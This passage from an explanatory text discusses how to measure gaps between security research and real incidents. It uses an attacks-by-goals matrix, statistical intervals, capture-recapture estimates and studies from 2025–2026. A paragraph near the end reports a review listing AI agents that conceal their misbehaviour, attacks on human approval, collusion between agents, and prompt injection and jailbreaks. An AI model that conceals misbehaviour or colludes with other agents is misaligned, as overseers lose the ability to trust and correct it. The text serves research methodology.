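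exp(1.96 · √(1/6 − 1/50 + 1/4 − 1/200)) ≈ 3.4,

which gives a range from about 1.8 to 20. Sampling error alone would therefore be a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap could be modest or enormous.

A second coder then argues that 12 papers labelled as integrity, on false claims of model ownership and forged watermarks, concern accountability instead, because these attacks make the evidence point to the wrong party. If the analyst relabels these papers, which are 6% of the total, 16 papers concern accountability, r rises to 8%, the gap falls to 4 points and the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio's interval now runs from about 0.6 to 3.6, which includes 1, so the data no longer show that accountability is neglected.

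Distinguishing direct targets from later consequences helps to settle the disagreement. A forged watermark directly attacks authenticity and threatens accountability only if someone acts on the false attribution. If the analyst counts only direct targets, most of the 12 papers are not counted under accountability, but the same rule must apply to the incidents. If accountability was only a later consequence in 3 of the 6 incidents, t falls to 6% and the ratio is 3. Counting direct targets among papers and all consequences among incidents would exaggerate the gap. This mistake is easy to make because papers describe what the attacker tried to do, while incident reports describe what happened afterwards.

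Differences in reporting could matter even more. Suppose the database contains 20% of all attacks on other goals but only 5% of attacks on accountability. The 6 recorded attacks on accountability would represent 120 real ones, and the other 44 incidents would represent 220. The true share of accountability would be 120 out of 340, or about 35%. Even with the 12 papers relabelled, the ratio would be about 4.4. Attacks on accountability could also be over-reported, since a company that deceives a regulator is more newsworthy than a spammer who gets past a filter.

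Nobody knows the real reporting rates, and the intervals leave out this uncertainty because they treat the incidents as a random sample, which no public database provides. A report would do better to give the ratio under several codings and assumed reporting rates. If accountability looked neglected under all of them, the finding would be fairly solid.

### What an empty cell can mean

A cell with no papers might be empty because the attack is impossible. For example, someone who can only send queries to a model that does not learn from them cannot alter its training data. To mark a cell as impossible, the analyst needs a proof or an argument from the definitions, with its assumptions stated. Du and Chen prove that their system never blames an agent whose recorded conduct met its duties, but the proof applies only to their system and only while nobody steals a signing key.

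The cell might also be empty because nobody has tried the attack, as seems to have been true of sponge examples when Papernot and colleagues published their first survey in 2016. Or researchers may have tried and failed, but published nothing because failed attacks are hard to publish. The cell looks the same in both cases, though asking researchers might show which one applies.

Finally, the attack may have been published under another name. The analyst can test for this by running two separate searches, one for the names of goals and one for the names of attacks. If the first finds n₁ relevant papers, the second finds n₂, and m papers appear in both, a rough estimate of the total is

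N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the searches find 10 and 16 papers on accountability, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 40. The searches found 22 different papers, so about 18 would still be missing.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, and here they probably aren't. A paper that describes its subject as watermark spoofing is less likely than others to use the word "accountability". This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The estimate is still a useful sign that a column may be far from complete, and computing it takes only one extra search.

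An analyst should therefore label each empty cell "impossible", "searched without result" or "not yet searched". An analyst who finds papers under another name can fill the cell.

### Severity and quality

Counting incidents gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. An attack on accountability that leads to an innocent person's dismissal may matter more than a hundred spam messages that get past a filter. Severity can be included by scoring each incident and calculating the goal's share of the total score. In the invented example, if the 6 accountability incidents each scored 3 and the other 44 each scored 1, accountability's share would rise from 12% to 29%. If the accountability incidents each scored 1 and the others 3, it would fall to about 4%.

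The scores therefore have a large effect, and there is no neutral way to choose them. CVSS doesn't help because it has no metric for accountability. The analyst could ask for scores from both the people who run the systems and those who bear the losses, such as customers and suppliers, and publish the results with and without the scores.

A simple count of papers hides differences in their quality, just as a count of incidents hides differences in severity. Ten simulations of an attack may be weaker evidence than one test on a working product. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) shows one way to record these differences. It reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan records, and coded how each treated eight practical concerns, including efficiency and whether an attacker could make the required changes. The studies consistently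 prioritised whether an attack worked and covered the other concerns unevenly.

Researchers in international development and health care face a similar problem when deciding which studies to fund, and they use evidence gap maps to help. These are tables with interventions, such as school meals, in the rows and outcomes, such as attendance, in the columns. Each cell shows the studies that exist, and many maps use colour to show how much confidence each study deserves, so that a cell full of weak studies does not look well covered. Some maps also distinguish topics with no studies from topics that have studies but no up-to-date review. Accountability in machine learning may be closer to the second case, because much of the work on it appears under other names.

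Evidence gap maps show gaps in research but do not usually rank them, so users have to decide which empty cells matter. In a matrix of attacks and goals, colour could distinguish simulations, tests on realistic systems and real attacks, much as the maturity levels in ATLAS do, but the severity of the threats would still need a separate rating.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rao and colleagues compared 967 risks described by researchers, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. They calculated 95% intervals for the differences between each category's share of the risks and its share of the cases. The table shows some of their results, with the coverage gap added. The rows on security attacks and private information belong to one larger category.

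| Category | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents | Coverage gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 17% | 22% | +5 |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% | +7 |
| Leaks of private information | 6% | 7% | +1 |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 6% | 1% | −5 |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 7% | 2% | −5 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% | −14 |

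Taken literally, the table suggests that researchers pay too much attention to attacks on AI systems. Rao and colleagues advise against a similar conclusion about social and economic harm, which develops slowly and attracts less news coverage, and they consider researchers' interest in it forward-looking. On security, however, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of work on adversarial robustness has yet to show significant practical impact. The figures aren't enough to decide between these views, because attacks would make up the same low share of incidents whether they went undetected or never happened.

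Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared 319 incidents involving AI companies with 359 papers from four security conferences. More than half of the papers were about adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction, but the categories covering model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content were the largest group of incidents, at 26%. The researchers acknowledge that the conferences favour technical topics and that the incident database over-represents newsworthy events. Both biases would widen the mismatch.

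Neither comparison sorts its material by security goal, so neither measures the coverage gap for accountability. Baek and colleagues come closer on the research side. They reviewed 66 studies of AI agent security and included "oversight and accountability" among the properties that an attack can violate. Their table lists 32 families of threats, 26 of which concern an agent's own functions or its interactions with others. Three of those 26 are labelled "oversight and accountability": agents that conceal their misbehaviour, attacks on human approval, and collusion between agents.

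Baek and colleagues then looked at 22 studies that tested attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most were about prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent reads), jailbreaks (bypassing a model's safety restrictions), poisoned memory or misused tools, and 16 of the 22 tested only single agents. Fewer covered human oversight and governance. They stress that these results describe their sample and do not prove a gap in all research, because the sample excluded studies without public materials.

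They compared these tests with the threats described in the literature, not with incidents. Someone could extend the work by coding real incidents with the same properties, but there may not be enough of them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, describes an extensive academic literature and relatively few documented operational incidents. With so few, even a result of zero would mean little. If none of 10 randomly chosen incidents involved an attack on accountability, the upper 95% limit for its true share would be

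1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.
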